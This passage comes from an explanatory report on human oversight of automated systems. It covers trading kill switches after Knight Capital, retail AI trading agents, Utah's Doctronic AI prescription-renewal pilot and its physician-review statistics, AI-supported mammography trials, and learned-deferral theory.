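EU law is more specific about the controls. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have automatic limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages they send. They must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a relevant event, and have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. Someone still has to decide to use it, and it would not have reversed Knight's 4 million completed trades. Trading venues must have a kill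 function of their own and limit how many orders each member sends per second, according to the rules published by Better Regulation.

Knight's trades averaged only about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each order would probably have caught few of them. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) tells firms in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) to also check the running total of child orders against the parent order, to catch loops. If a customer had asked for 1,000 shares, this check would block the eleventh child order for 100. ESMA also distinguishes soft blocks, which warn traders but let them proceed, from hard blocks, which traders cannot override on their own or avoid by splitting an order.

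An automatic limit, like a bank's fraud threshold, is a decision that people make in advance. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares. At the average rate, the position passed that limit in about a second, but nothing connected the limit to the router.

The drawback is that a limit can block an unusual but sensible trade as well as a malfunction. When prices fall sharply, a firm may need to sell far more than usual to reduce its risk, and a block could increase its losses. A person can distinguish the two cases but takes longer. The EU regulation combines automatic limits with human judgement. The trading system must switch off automatically after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Trading therefore stops even if nobody is paying attention, whereas Knight's system kept trading.

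### How far AI agents trade on their own

Firms have long traded without a person approving each order, and ESMA notes that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception. Firms mostly use AI at an earlier stage. Some use neural networks or generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms turn into orders, often with no human intervention. The Financial Stability Board lists volatility forecasting and market sentiment analysis among the current uses of AI in capital markets.

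Institutional traders do not expect language-model agents to replace them soon, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts*).

Ordinary investors can already hand more of their trading to AI agents. In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase began letting assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade from customers' accounts within limits the customer sets (The News International, *Your AI agent can now trade your money*, 2026). In late September the US broker Robinhood went further and offered agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models to all of its roughly 29 million customers. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes agents that can make a trade every morning if certain conditions hold, or look for opportunities overnight. Each agent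 has its own account, and customers can limit how much it trades at a time and choose whether it must ask before each transaction.

A customer who chooses confirmation is an approver. One who leaves an agent trading overnight is nominally an observer, but only the limits protect her while she sleeps.

It is hard to say how many people use these agents this way. More than 150,000 customers had opened agent accounts through an earlier, more technical version, and Robinhood put agents' activity at nearly 30 million transactions a day, but neither figure shows how many customers had turned confirmation on. If those accounts produced all the transactions, each averaged about 200 a day, which seems high for completed trades.

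### What an investigator would lose

Knight's engineers could not find the fault while it was costing the firm money, so readable code was little help during the emergency. It was more useful afterwards, when an investigator could see that the counter had been moved, compare the eight servers, and send a flagged order through the old code to watch it loop. One replay would be enough, because unchanged software does the same thing every time it is given the same input.

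A trading agent built on a language model would lack the readable instructions, and a replay would be less conclusive. Suppose an agent makes a disastrous trade that it would make only once in 1,000 runs of the same situation. An investigator would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the trade again, and seeing it would not explain why the agent made it. A replay may be impossible if the supplier has withdrawn that version of the model. A firm can record what the agent read and which orders it sent. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, suggests tracking agents' actions and restricting their access to systems, according to Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). These records show what happened, but often not why the agent acted as it did, and tracing is harder when several agents work together.

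Responsibility would also be less clear with a retail agent. Knight developed the new code, installed it, traded with it and bore the loss. With a retail agent, one company supplies the model, a broker hosts it, and the customer gives the instruction and loses the money. Roberts reports Robinhood's position that hosting an agent is not financial advice and that acting on the agent's suggestions is like asking the internet or a friend. Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee have asked the SEC for its view, and Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* quotes their concern about "the accountability of AI developers".

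Responsibility is clearer for erroneous orders than for bad investments. The market access rule also covers orders that customers send through a broker's connection to an exchange, and it requires the broker to keep direct and exclusive control of the financial limits. So a broker could hardly blame the model's supplier if an agent sent a million duplicate orders and nothing stopped them. In the EU, ESMA holds an investment firm "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the trading rules when it uses someone else's algorithm. It also advises firms to consider retesting after they retrain a machine-learning component, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested change.

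Pre-trade limits would work as well on an agent as on Knight's router, since they apply to orders regardless of the reasoning behind them. But they catch only orders that look wrong, so an agent that misread a company's results and bought $200 of its shares every morning would stay within every limit, and its owner might take months to notice.

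## AI prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Physicians check every renewal at first and will check fewer if the system proves safe. The pilot was the first state-approved programme in the United States to let an AI system take part legally in such decisions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Doctronic also runs a free AI health assistant and sells video visits with physicians. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend a state rule for one company if the relevant regulator agrees.

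People who run out of a medicine often go without it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic hopes to remove one reason patients miss their medicines, the wait for a physician to renew a prescription.

### From the request to the pharmacy

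Suppose a man in Utah takes lisinopril for high blood pressure, has no refills left, and asks Doctronic's AI system to renew his prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, allows the system to renew it for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new treatment or change his dose. The agreement listed 192 drugs that the system could renew, including antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, and excluded controlled substances. After a limited number of renewals, he has to see a clinician in person or by video.

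He proves his identity through an outside verification company and uploads a photograph of his pill bottle or its label. The software matches the name, reads the drug and dose, and searches Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for a more recent prescription. It then asks him why he takes lisinopril and whether it works, and about his side effects, allergies, other medicines, and any recent illness or laboratory tests. If his answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends the renewal to his pharmacy, labelled as the work of an AI system.

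The system must pass the case to a physician if Surescripts shows a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if the case is too complex or falls outside the guidelines. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist can send a renewal back to one. But if the software cannot read the label or match the name, it turns the patient away with an email address for technical support instead of passing the case to a physician.

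Much depends on what the patient knows. If nobody told him that his last blood test showed his kidneys were failing, he will honestly report no change in his health.

### Three phases of physician review

The agreement reduces the physician's part in three steps. It counts patients, although many accounts of the pilot count renewals.

| Phase | Patients | Physician's review | What she can still do about a mistake |
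|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every case, before the renewal reaches the pharmacy | Stop the renewal |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every case, afterwards | Contact the patient, who may already be taking the drug |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Correct the cases in the sample and look for patterns |

In every phase, the AI system gathers and analyses the information, and physicians decide the cases it escalates. The phases differ in who decides when the system recommends a renewal. In phase one, a physician approves the renewal. In phase two, the system renews the prescription and then informs the physician, which is level 7 on the ten-level scale. In phase three, the physician audits some renewals but never sees most of them, although each one still carries a physician's name.

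Phase three also includes a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system. These reviews could reveal a steady rise in escalations, but a wrong renewal that nobody escalated would be found only if it was in the monthly sample or harmed someone who reported it.

### The first five months

In May, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Doctronic's physicians reviewed both groups. The first reviewer agreed with 91% of the recommendations and asked for more information on the other 9%, which a second physician then reviewed. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found renewal appropriate given the information the AI system had gathered. Both the 91% and 97% figures have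 circulated as the physicians' rate of agreement with the recommendations.

Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages give these approximate numbers:

| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| Recommended, and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| Recommended, and only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Recommended, and neither agreed | 22 |
| Escalated, and physicians thought this right | 193 |
| Escalated, and physicians thought this too cautious | 87 |

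The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor because a second physician saw only the cases that the first had queried, so a second opinion could turn disagreement into agreement but never the reverse. If second physicians had also read the 655 accepted renewals and queried 5% of them, another 33 would have been in doubt. The 91% figure better measures how often a physician is satisfied with the system's work, though the other 9% were not necessarily mistakes. For example, a reviewer who wants to know a patient's latest blood pressure may approve the renewal once she has it.

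The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for its medical board, also reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. That is a fair standard for matters of judgement, but two physicians who read the same interview can both agree with the system and be wrong if the interview is missing a relevant fact.

After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk from the disagreements it reported as minor to moderate at worst. These results are reassuring about the pilot, but a physician had approved every renewal, so they are much weaker evidence of how the system would perform alone. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found potential weaknesses,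 which the office thought unlikely to harm typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had left most measurements of benefit for later phases.

Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more of the cases it had escalated too cautiously. That would spare some patients a wait, but it would also lower the threshold for approval for everyone, including patients whom the system had been right to escalate. The results above would then come from a version of the system no longer in use.

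### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The board argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision, because the physician has to adjust doses, look for side effects and interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without these checks, it wrote, patients might stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

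Officials refused the next day. They wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the pilot was still in phase one, so a licensed physician reviewed every decision and the programme already met the standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. They also noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and objected that such recommendations should come from public meetings.

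The state's answer is persuasive for phase one, because a patient whose renewal a physician reads before it goes out is probably no worse off than one whose usual clinic approves it from a long queue. But it doesn't address the later phases, when patients will get the drug without the fresh clinical decision that the board considers essential. Officials promised in reply that the system would first have to demonstrate consistent safety, so the main issue is the quality of the evidence from phase one.

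### How much of the record the system needs

Critics of the pilot also objected that the system decides without the patient's full medical record. Surescripts holds a history of prescriptions, but a full record includes test results, diagnoses, hospital letters and notes on why a physician stopped a drug. The office acknowledged in its May 2026 memorandum that such information can change a decision. For example, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder matters if a patient wants to renew a common type of antidepressant, but he may not mention it.

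In its defence, the office said that ordinary care often proceeds without the record too. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients they have never met, and Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation. The office conceded that these comparisons are limited, because a pharmacist at least talks to the patient, and past results matter most in long-term illness.

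The office considered three options. The strictest would allow a renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's record or the patient accepted a free video visit. The second, which the office recommended, would require Doctronic to suggest either of these steps and to ask patients who declined for their reasons. The third would change nothing. The office thought the strictest option would exclude too many people, and cited an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. That figure overstates the problem, since someone without a provider could still qualify through the free visit.

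The office also expected the strict rule to add little safety because the drug list already left out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug that the same memorandum cites as an example of one for which kidney tests matter. The memorandum also proposes that patients on certain blood thinners have current laboratory results on file before the system releases a renewal. A rule that required records only for drugs like these would fit the office's evidence better, and the man taking hay fever tablets would not need records to renew them.

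A commentator told Drug Topics (2026) that the patient's usual physician would not learn of a renewal without looking for it. If the physician had planned to stop the drug at the next visit, the renewal could undo that plan without the physician knowing.

### Developments since June

The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the licensing board on 25 June to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence of safety. It argued that agreement rates alone were not enough, because evaluators also need to know whether the system misses clinically important problems. Utah can waive only its own rules, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

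About seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. By then, the state had started an independent review of the data and formed a working group with the medical board. The review addresses an early criticism by Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, she thought the pilot deserved thoughtful analysis but noted that there was little information on performance and no plan for an independent evaluation. She is now on the state's list of healthcare AI advisers.

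The state has also made phase two harder to reach. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot used to advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines advances separately, once it reaches 250 prescriptions and the office approves. The office also removed two drugs from the pilot: flecainide, which controls heart rhythm, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines that can cause dependence. The agreement's first term ran until October 2026, and an extension is not automatic. The FAQ announces neither an extension nor a move to phase two.

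In October the state approved three more health pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). They cover prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and the state announced them together with outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

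The rules for starting new treatments, as in the acne pilot, are stricter than Doctronic's. Two independent physicians must approve each prescription at first, and review can become retrospective only after the system reaches at least 95% agreement with physicians. After a severe adverse event, every case goes back to physicians. Doctronic's pilot does not have to meet the 95% threshold, but a system with the same results would pass or fail depending on how agreement is defined, because the rate is 91% under one definition and 97% under another.

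### What a run without errors can prove

Suppose phase one ends with 250 renewals and not a single serious error. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a system that makes a serious mistake once in 200 cases will often get through 250 without one. If the true rate is p, and cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

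p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If physicians check 250 cases and find no serious error, the upper limit on the serious error rate is about 1.2%. If they still find none after 1,250 cases, the total after phase two, the limit is 0.24%, or 240 serious errors in every 100,000 renewals. The real rate could be far lower, but to rule out anything above one in 10,000, physicians would have to check about 30,000 cases without finding a serious error.

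The pilot's error rate could be higher than these limits suggest. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost at once for a second or third prescription. If 250 prescriptions came from only 100 patients, and the system's mistakes came from misunderstanding a patient's health, the evidence would amount to closer to 100 independent cases, and the upper limit on the error rate would be about 3%. Reviewers may also miss errors. If they catch only half, finding none in 250 cases is compatible with an error rate of 2.4%.

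The agreement requires physicians to review all 1,000 phase-two cases afterwards, while Fierce Healthcare describes a 10% sample. With a 10% sample, physicians would check 350 cases across the two phases, and the limit would be about 0.85%, more than three times as high as with full review.

The new rule applies the 250-prescription review to each medicine group separately. Under the old rule, the first 250 prescriptions might have included 245 for blood pressure and five for blood thinners. If all five were free of errors, the error rate for blood thinners could still plausibly be as high as 45%. The drug list has nine classes, so if the state uses those as its groups, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group has advanced. The plausible error rate for each group will then have its own upper limit of 1.2%. Even so, the 250 prescriptions in the blood-thinner class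 could be mostly for aspirin, which would leave few reviews of the other drugs in that class.

These limits apply only to the version of the system that handled the cases. If Doctronic tunes the system after 1,000 renewals, the new version has no cases of its own. A plan for such changes, even one a regulator has approved in advance, is not evidence of how the new version performs. The company could rerun the stored interviews through the new version, as a bank can rerun old payments. That would show which recommendations changed, but not what the new version would have asked the patients.

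Reviewers would be slow to detect a problem in phase three. At 1,000 renewals a month and a serious error rate of 0.24%, the system would make about 2.4 serious errors a month. With a 10% sample, a reviewer would see one about every four months on average, during which the system would make about ten, and would still have to recognise it as an error. With a 5% sample, the interval would be about eight months.

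### What a physician's approval adds

All of this relies on physicians to notice when the system is wrong, and randomised trials give some reason to doubt that they reliably do. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult language model advice that was correct in every case, while the other half could consult advice that the researchers had deliberately made wrong in three cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Because only half of the second group's advice was wrong, the drop in accuracy on those three cases may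 have been about twice as large.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), a larger trial, found a similar result with 457 US hospital clinicians, most of them physicians. They read descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model, which should have exposed the bias. Their accuracy with the biased model was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, and the improvement from seeing this information was too small to distinguish from chance.

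Neither trial tested prescription renewals, and written cases carry no risk to a real patient. Doctronic's reviewers queried 9% of recommendations, so they were not simply approving everything. But the trials contained far more wrong advice than a good renewal system would produce, so they did not test how reviewers can become complacent after a long run of sensible proposals.

Even an attentive physician can miss mistakes, because she mostly reads what the system collected. Suppose ten of 1,000 recommendations are seriously wrong, but only four of those mistakes are visible in the interview. A physician who catches all four still approves six bad renewals. With the full record, she could miss three of the ten and still do better. The argument over records therefore also applies to phase one, even though a physician reads every case.

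The independent review could measure both weaknesses. For a random sample of approved renewals, outside physicians could read the patient's full record and make their own decision before seeing the system's recommendation. The errors they found that the first reviewer had missed would give an estimate of how many she misses. The review could also separate the errors she might have caught in the interview from those that only the record would have revealed, since more reviewing time would help only with the first kind.

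## Breast screening and the choice of which cases a person reads

The Utah pilot sets one level of physician review for all the renewals in a phase. A screening service can instead decide how much human attention each patient gets. In standard European breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray), although only five or six women in 1,000 turn out to have cancer. Radiologists are scarce, and most of their second readings confirm that a woman is healthy. Software that could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader would save a lot of work, provided it rarely made mistakes.

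### How MASAI divided the readings

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested this idea in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to either ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the AI-supported route:

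1. Software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, on a scale meant to put about a tenth of mammograms at each score.
2. A mammogram with a score of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and a mammogram with a score of 10 went to two.
3. The radiologist could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, but she had instructions to read the images before she turned the marks on.
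4. The software flagged the riskiest 1% or so as extra-high risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
5. The radiologist cleared the woman, recalled her, or took the case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists.

Mammograms that the software failed to analyse got ordinary double reading, so a breakdown led to more human attention.

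The AI system allocated human effort, but a radiologist still read every image and made the diagnosis. Radiologists often overruled the system. Despite their instructions, they recalled only 38.9% of the women it flagged as extra-high risk.

### More cancers from fewer readings

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
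| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women had found a gain of about 20%, just short of statistical significance. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the gain may have grown because the radiologists learned to work with the software as the trial went on.

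The trial cannot separate the effects of the different kinds of help. Removing the second reader saves work but is unlikely to reveal more cancers, so the extra cancers detected presumably came from the scores and marks. The researchers showed the scores because they hoped radiologists would look harder at high-risk images and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. This uses automation bias deliberately, but it could harm a woman whose cancer got a low score.

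Her cancer would probably be found as an interval cancer, one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next, or within two years of the last screening. Many of the cancers that screening misses are found this way. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found a rate 12% lower with AI support, but the true difference could plausibly lie between 35% lower and 18% higher. The researchers set out to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI support, and they narrowly did, but they did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

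The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. Radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Most of the other 65 were probably growing slowly enough to wait for the next screening, and some might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. However, 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, and low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase, which is somewhat reassuring.

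The same doubt applies to sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening finds, which rose from 73.8% to 80.5% (338 of 420). Finding a harmless cancer raises this figure as much as finding a deadly one. The next screening round should help to settle this, because women whose cancers radiologists found early should then have fewer advanced ones.

### A German study without random assignment

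PRAIM, a study in the German screening programme, was much larger than MASAI but left more to the radiologists. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, as usual, and each chose case by case whether to use a viewer with AI support. A woman counted in the AI group if at least one of her radiologists used that viewer.

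The software, made by the German company Vara, tagged 57% of mammograms as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these mammograms clear, the software showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider. Because this alert came only after she had formed her own view, the risk of automation bias was lower than in MASAI, where the radiologist saw the risk score before looking at the image. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their assessment in 1,077 cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

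After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other group, a gain of 17.6%. The recall rate was about the same in both groups.

That gain depends heavily on the adjustment. The worklist showed the "normal" tag before a radiologist chose a viewer, and some radiologists read the normal cases with AI support, then switched to their old software for the rest. They did this partly because the new viewer could not at first enlarge all four images together, a feature that helps with difficult cases. The comparison group therefore contained more suspicious mammograms, and the unadjusted rates were closer together, at 6.4 and 6.0. Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis to give most weight to cases that could easily have ended up in either group. Their correction held up under several checks, but a randomised trial would not have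 needed it. Vara also updated the AI models three times during the study, so the result is an average over several versions.

The radiologists had in effect decided for themselves which cases to read with AI support, partly because of a missing zoom function. Anyone who evaluates a system with optional AI support should record when people choose to use it.

### When a system should hand over a case

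Both studies set thresholds on how suspicious the software found an image. Neither threshold took account of which mammograms radiologists tend to misread. The theory of learned deferral does. In this theory, a system learns from past cases both how to answer and when to leave the answer to a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced the approach, and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave it a firmer mathematical basis. With the cost of the person's time written separately, training aims to minimise

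L(h, r) = E[(1 − r(x)) × ℓ(h(x), y) + r(x) × (ℓ(m, y) + c(x))]

The terms mean:

- **x** is what the machine can see, such as a mammogram, and **y** is the truth, such as cancer or no cancer.
- **h(x)** is the machine's answer and **m** is the person's.
- **ℓ** is the loss from an answer, given the truth. A missed cancer can have a larger loss than a needless recall.
- **c(x)** is the cost of the person's time on this case.
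- **r(x)** is 0 if the machine decides and 1 if it defers to the person.
- **E** is the average over all cases.

Because r(x) is either 0 or 1, only one half of the formula counts for any case. The lowest total comes from deferring exactly when

E[ℓ(h(x), y) | x] > E[ℓ(m, y) | x] + c(x)

The machine decides unless its expected loss exceeds the person's expected loss plus the cost of their time. This comparison is made for every case, whereas the bank's expected-cost calculation was a similar comparison made once for all its loans.

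Suppose any wrong answer costs 1 and a radiologist's time costs 0.02 per mammogram. With invented error rates, the rule divides three mammograms like this:

| Mammogram | Machine's expected loss | Person's expected loss | Person's loss plus time | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | Machine |
| Scar from earlier surgery | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.07 | Person |
| Very dense tissue | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.37 | Machine |

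The total expected loss is 0.01 + 0.07 + 0.30 = 0.38. A simpler rule that defers whenever the machine has more than a 10% chance of being wrong would also send the dense mammogram to the person, and the total would rise to 0.45. The machine is more likely to misread that mammogram than the others, but the person is even more likely to misread it.

Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that often misses melanomas without pigment. Passing these cases to a doctor makes matters worse if the doctor misses even more of them. They also prove that choosing which cases to pass on by the model's uncertainty alone is enough only when the person's expected loss is the same for every case.

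A patient with dense tissue might fairly object to a 30% chance of error from anyone. The basic theory allows only two choices, and a hospital would do better to add a third, such as an ultrasound scan or a second radiologist. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes later work that extends the theory to several experts.

To train such a system, a developer needs past cases with the truth and with the person's own answers. Choosing r directly is hard because a yes-or-no switch gives the training process no gradual improvement to follow. Mozannar and Sontag get round this by treating "defer" as one more possible answer, alongside "cancer" and "no cancer". The model gives each answer a probability, and training minimises

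−log p(y) − [m = y] × log p(defer)

where [m = y] is 1 if the person was right and 0 if she was wrong. The model always gains by making the true answer more probable, but it gains from "defer" only on cases the person got right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that, for a sufficiently flexible model with enough data, this leads to the best rule when the person's time costs nothing. They also show how to include a time cost.

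Training both parts together also lets the model specialise. Suppose radiologists read mammograms with breast implants almost perfectly. A small model trained alone would use some of its limited capacity on these mammograms, while one trained with deferral could leave them to the radiologists and get better at the rest.

Like the bank's expected-cost formula, learned deferral treats the person's error rates as fixed. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) points out that it also ignores how information from the AI changes the person's beliefs. A radiologist who receives only hard cases may come to expect cancer more often, and the system would then be relying on error rates that no longer apply to her. A model update can also make the deferral rule outdated if the machine then errs on different cases.

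### Cases that look alike

If neither the radiologist nor the software can distinguish a mammogram with cancer from one without it, no way of dividing the work between them will get both mammograms right. The hospital needs more information, such as an earlier mammogram or another kind of scan.

More often, the person can distinguish cases that the machine cannot. In MASAI's AI-supported group, radiologists recalled 169 women because of self-reported symptoms. A woman with a lump may have a mammogram that looks just like a healthy woman's, and a deferral rule that uses only the image has to treat the two women alike. A service that let software clear women by itself would need a separate rule to send anyone with symptoms to a person.

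*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies the reverse arrangement, in which the person decides which cases to hand to the machine. In its example, the person and the machine each sort cases into four categories, using different features. In one of the person's categories the right answer is always 40, so she never needs help there. In the other three, the right answer depends mostly on features that only the machine can see.

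A machine designed to be as accurate as possible on all cases gives up some accuracy on the three categories it will receive to do better on the one it never will. The pair's average squared error is then 54.5. A machine designed only for those three categories reduces the pair's error to 5.3, even though it would do worse than the first machine if it handled every case alone, with an error of about 268 instead of 202. A hospital that chose between them on stand-alone accuracy would therefore buy the machine that makes the pair less accurate.

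Greenwood and colleagues also show that finding the best machine for such a pair is computationally hard in general. A developer can repeatedly redesign the machine for the cases people hand over to it. This often works quite well, but it can settle on a design that is not the best.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Experiments have often found worse results than a good division could achieve in theory. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating content. Combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI system and to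 lose when the AI system was better.

This comparison is demanding. If a doctor alone is right 70% of the time, an AI system alone 90%, and the two together 85%, the combination counts as a loss even though the doctor has improved by 15 percentage points. She would have been right more often if she had accepted all the AI's answers, but she had no way to know which of her disagreements with it were mistakes.

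Experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 studies behind the meta-analysis and finds that most overlooked ways to help participants learn, such as telling them whether a decision was right. Studies that gave this feedback had somewhat better results. Explanations from the AI system were associated with gains when participants also got feedback and with losses when they did not. These are comparisons between different studies, so the patterns still need to be tested in an experiment. Screening radiologists get some of this feedback, since they learn which of the women they recalled had cancer, but they may wait two years to learn whether a woman they cleared had it.

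Newer evidence with language models is more favourable to combining people and machines when they answer separately. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses on over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because people and models made different kinds of errors. Pooling separate answers also avoids the automation bias that appeared in the diagnostic trials, where physicians read the AI system's advice before they decided. Pooling takes more labour, so it suits difficult diagnoses better than routine screening.

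Amin and colleagues show how much independent errors matter. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a physician and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one flags a patient and the other's view is unknown, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%. But if both relied on the same shadow on the same X-ray, the second flag adds little, and a physician who treats it as independent confirmation will be far too confident.

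In their model, a weak AI system that mostly repeats what the physician already knows can make her decisions worse. As AI systems improve, leaving the decision entirely to AI eventually becomes the better choice, unless people also get better at using it. This result is theoretical, but it fits the meta-analysis, in which human-AI combinations did badly when the AI system was better at the task than the person.

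MASAI cannot show whether AI and radiologists together did better than the better of the two alone, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone. Another Swedish study, led by Karin Dembrower, compared AI alone with two radiologists and found them on par, AuntMinnie reported. Radiologists still contributed to the AI-alone result, because mammograms above the AI system's threshold went to a consensus meeting of two radiologists.

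### Leaving some images unread

Software that reports some images with no human reader already exists for chest X-rays. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report X-rays in which it finds nothing abnormal, and it leaves the others to radiologists. The Danish radiologist Louis Plesner and colleagues tested it on X-rays from 1,529 hospital patients. It would have cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays and ten of the 1,100 abnormal ones. That would spare radiologists only about one X-ray in 12, partly because most of the X-rays were abnormal.

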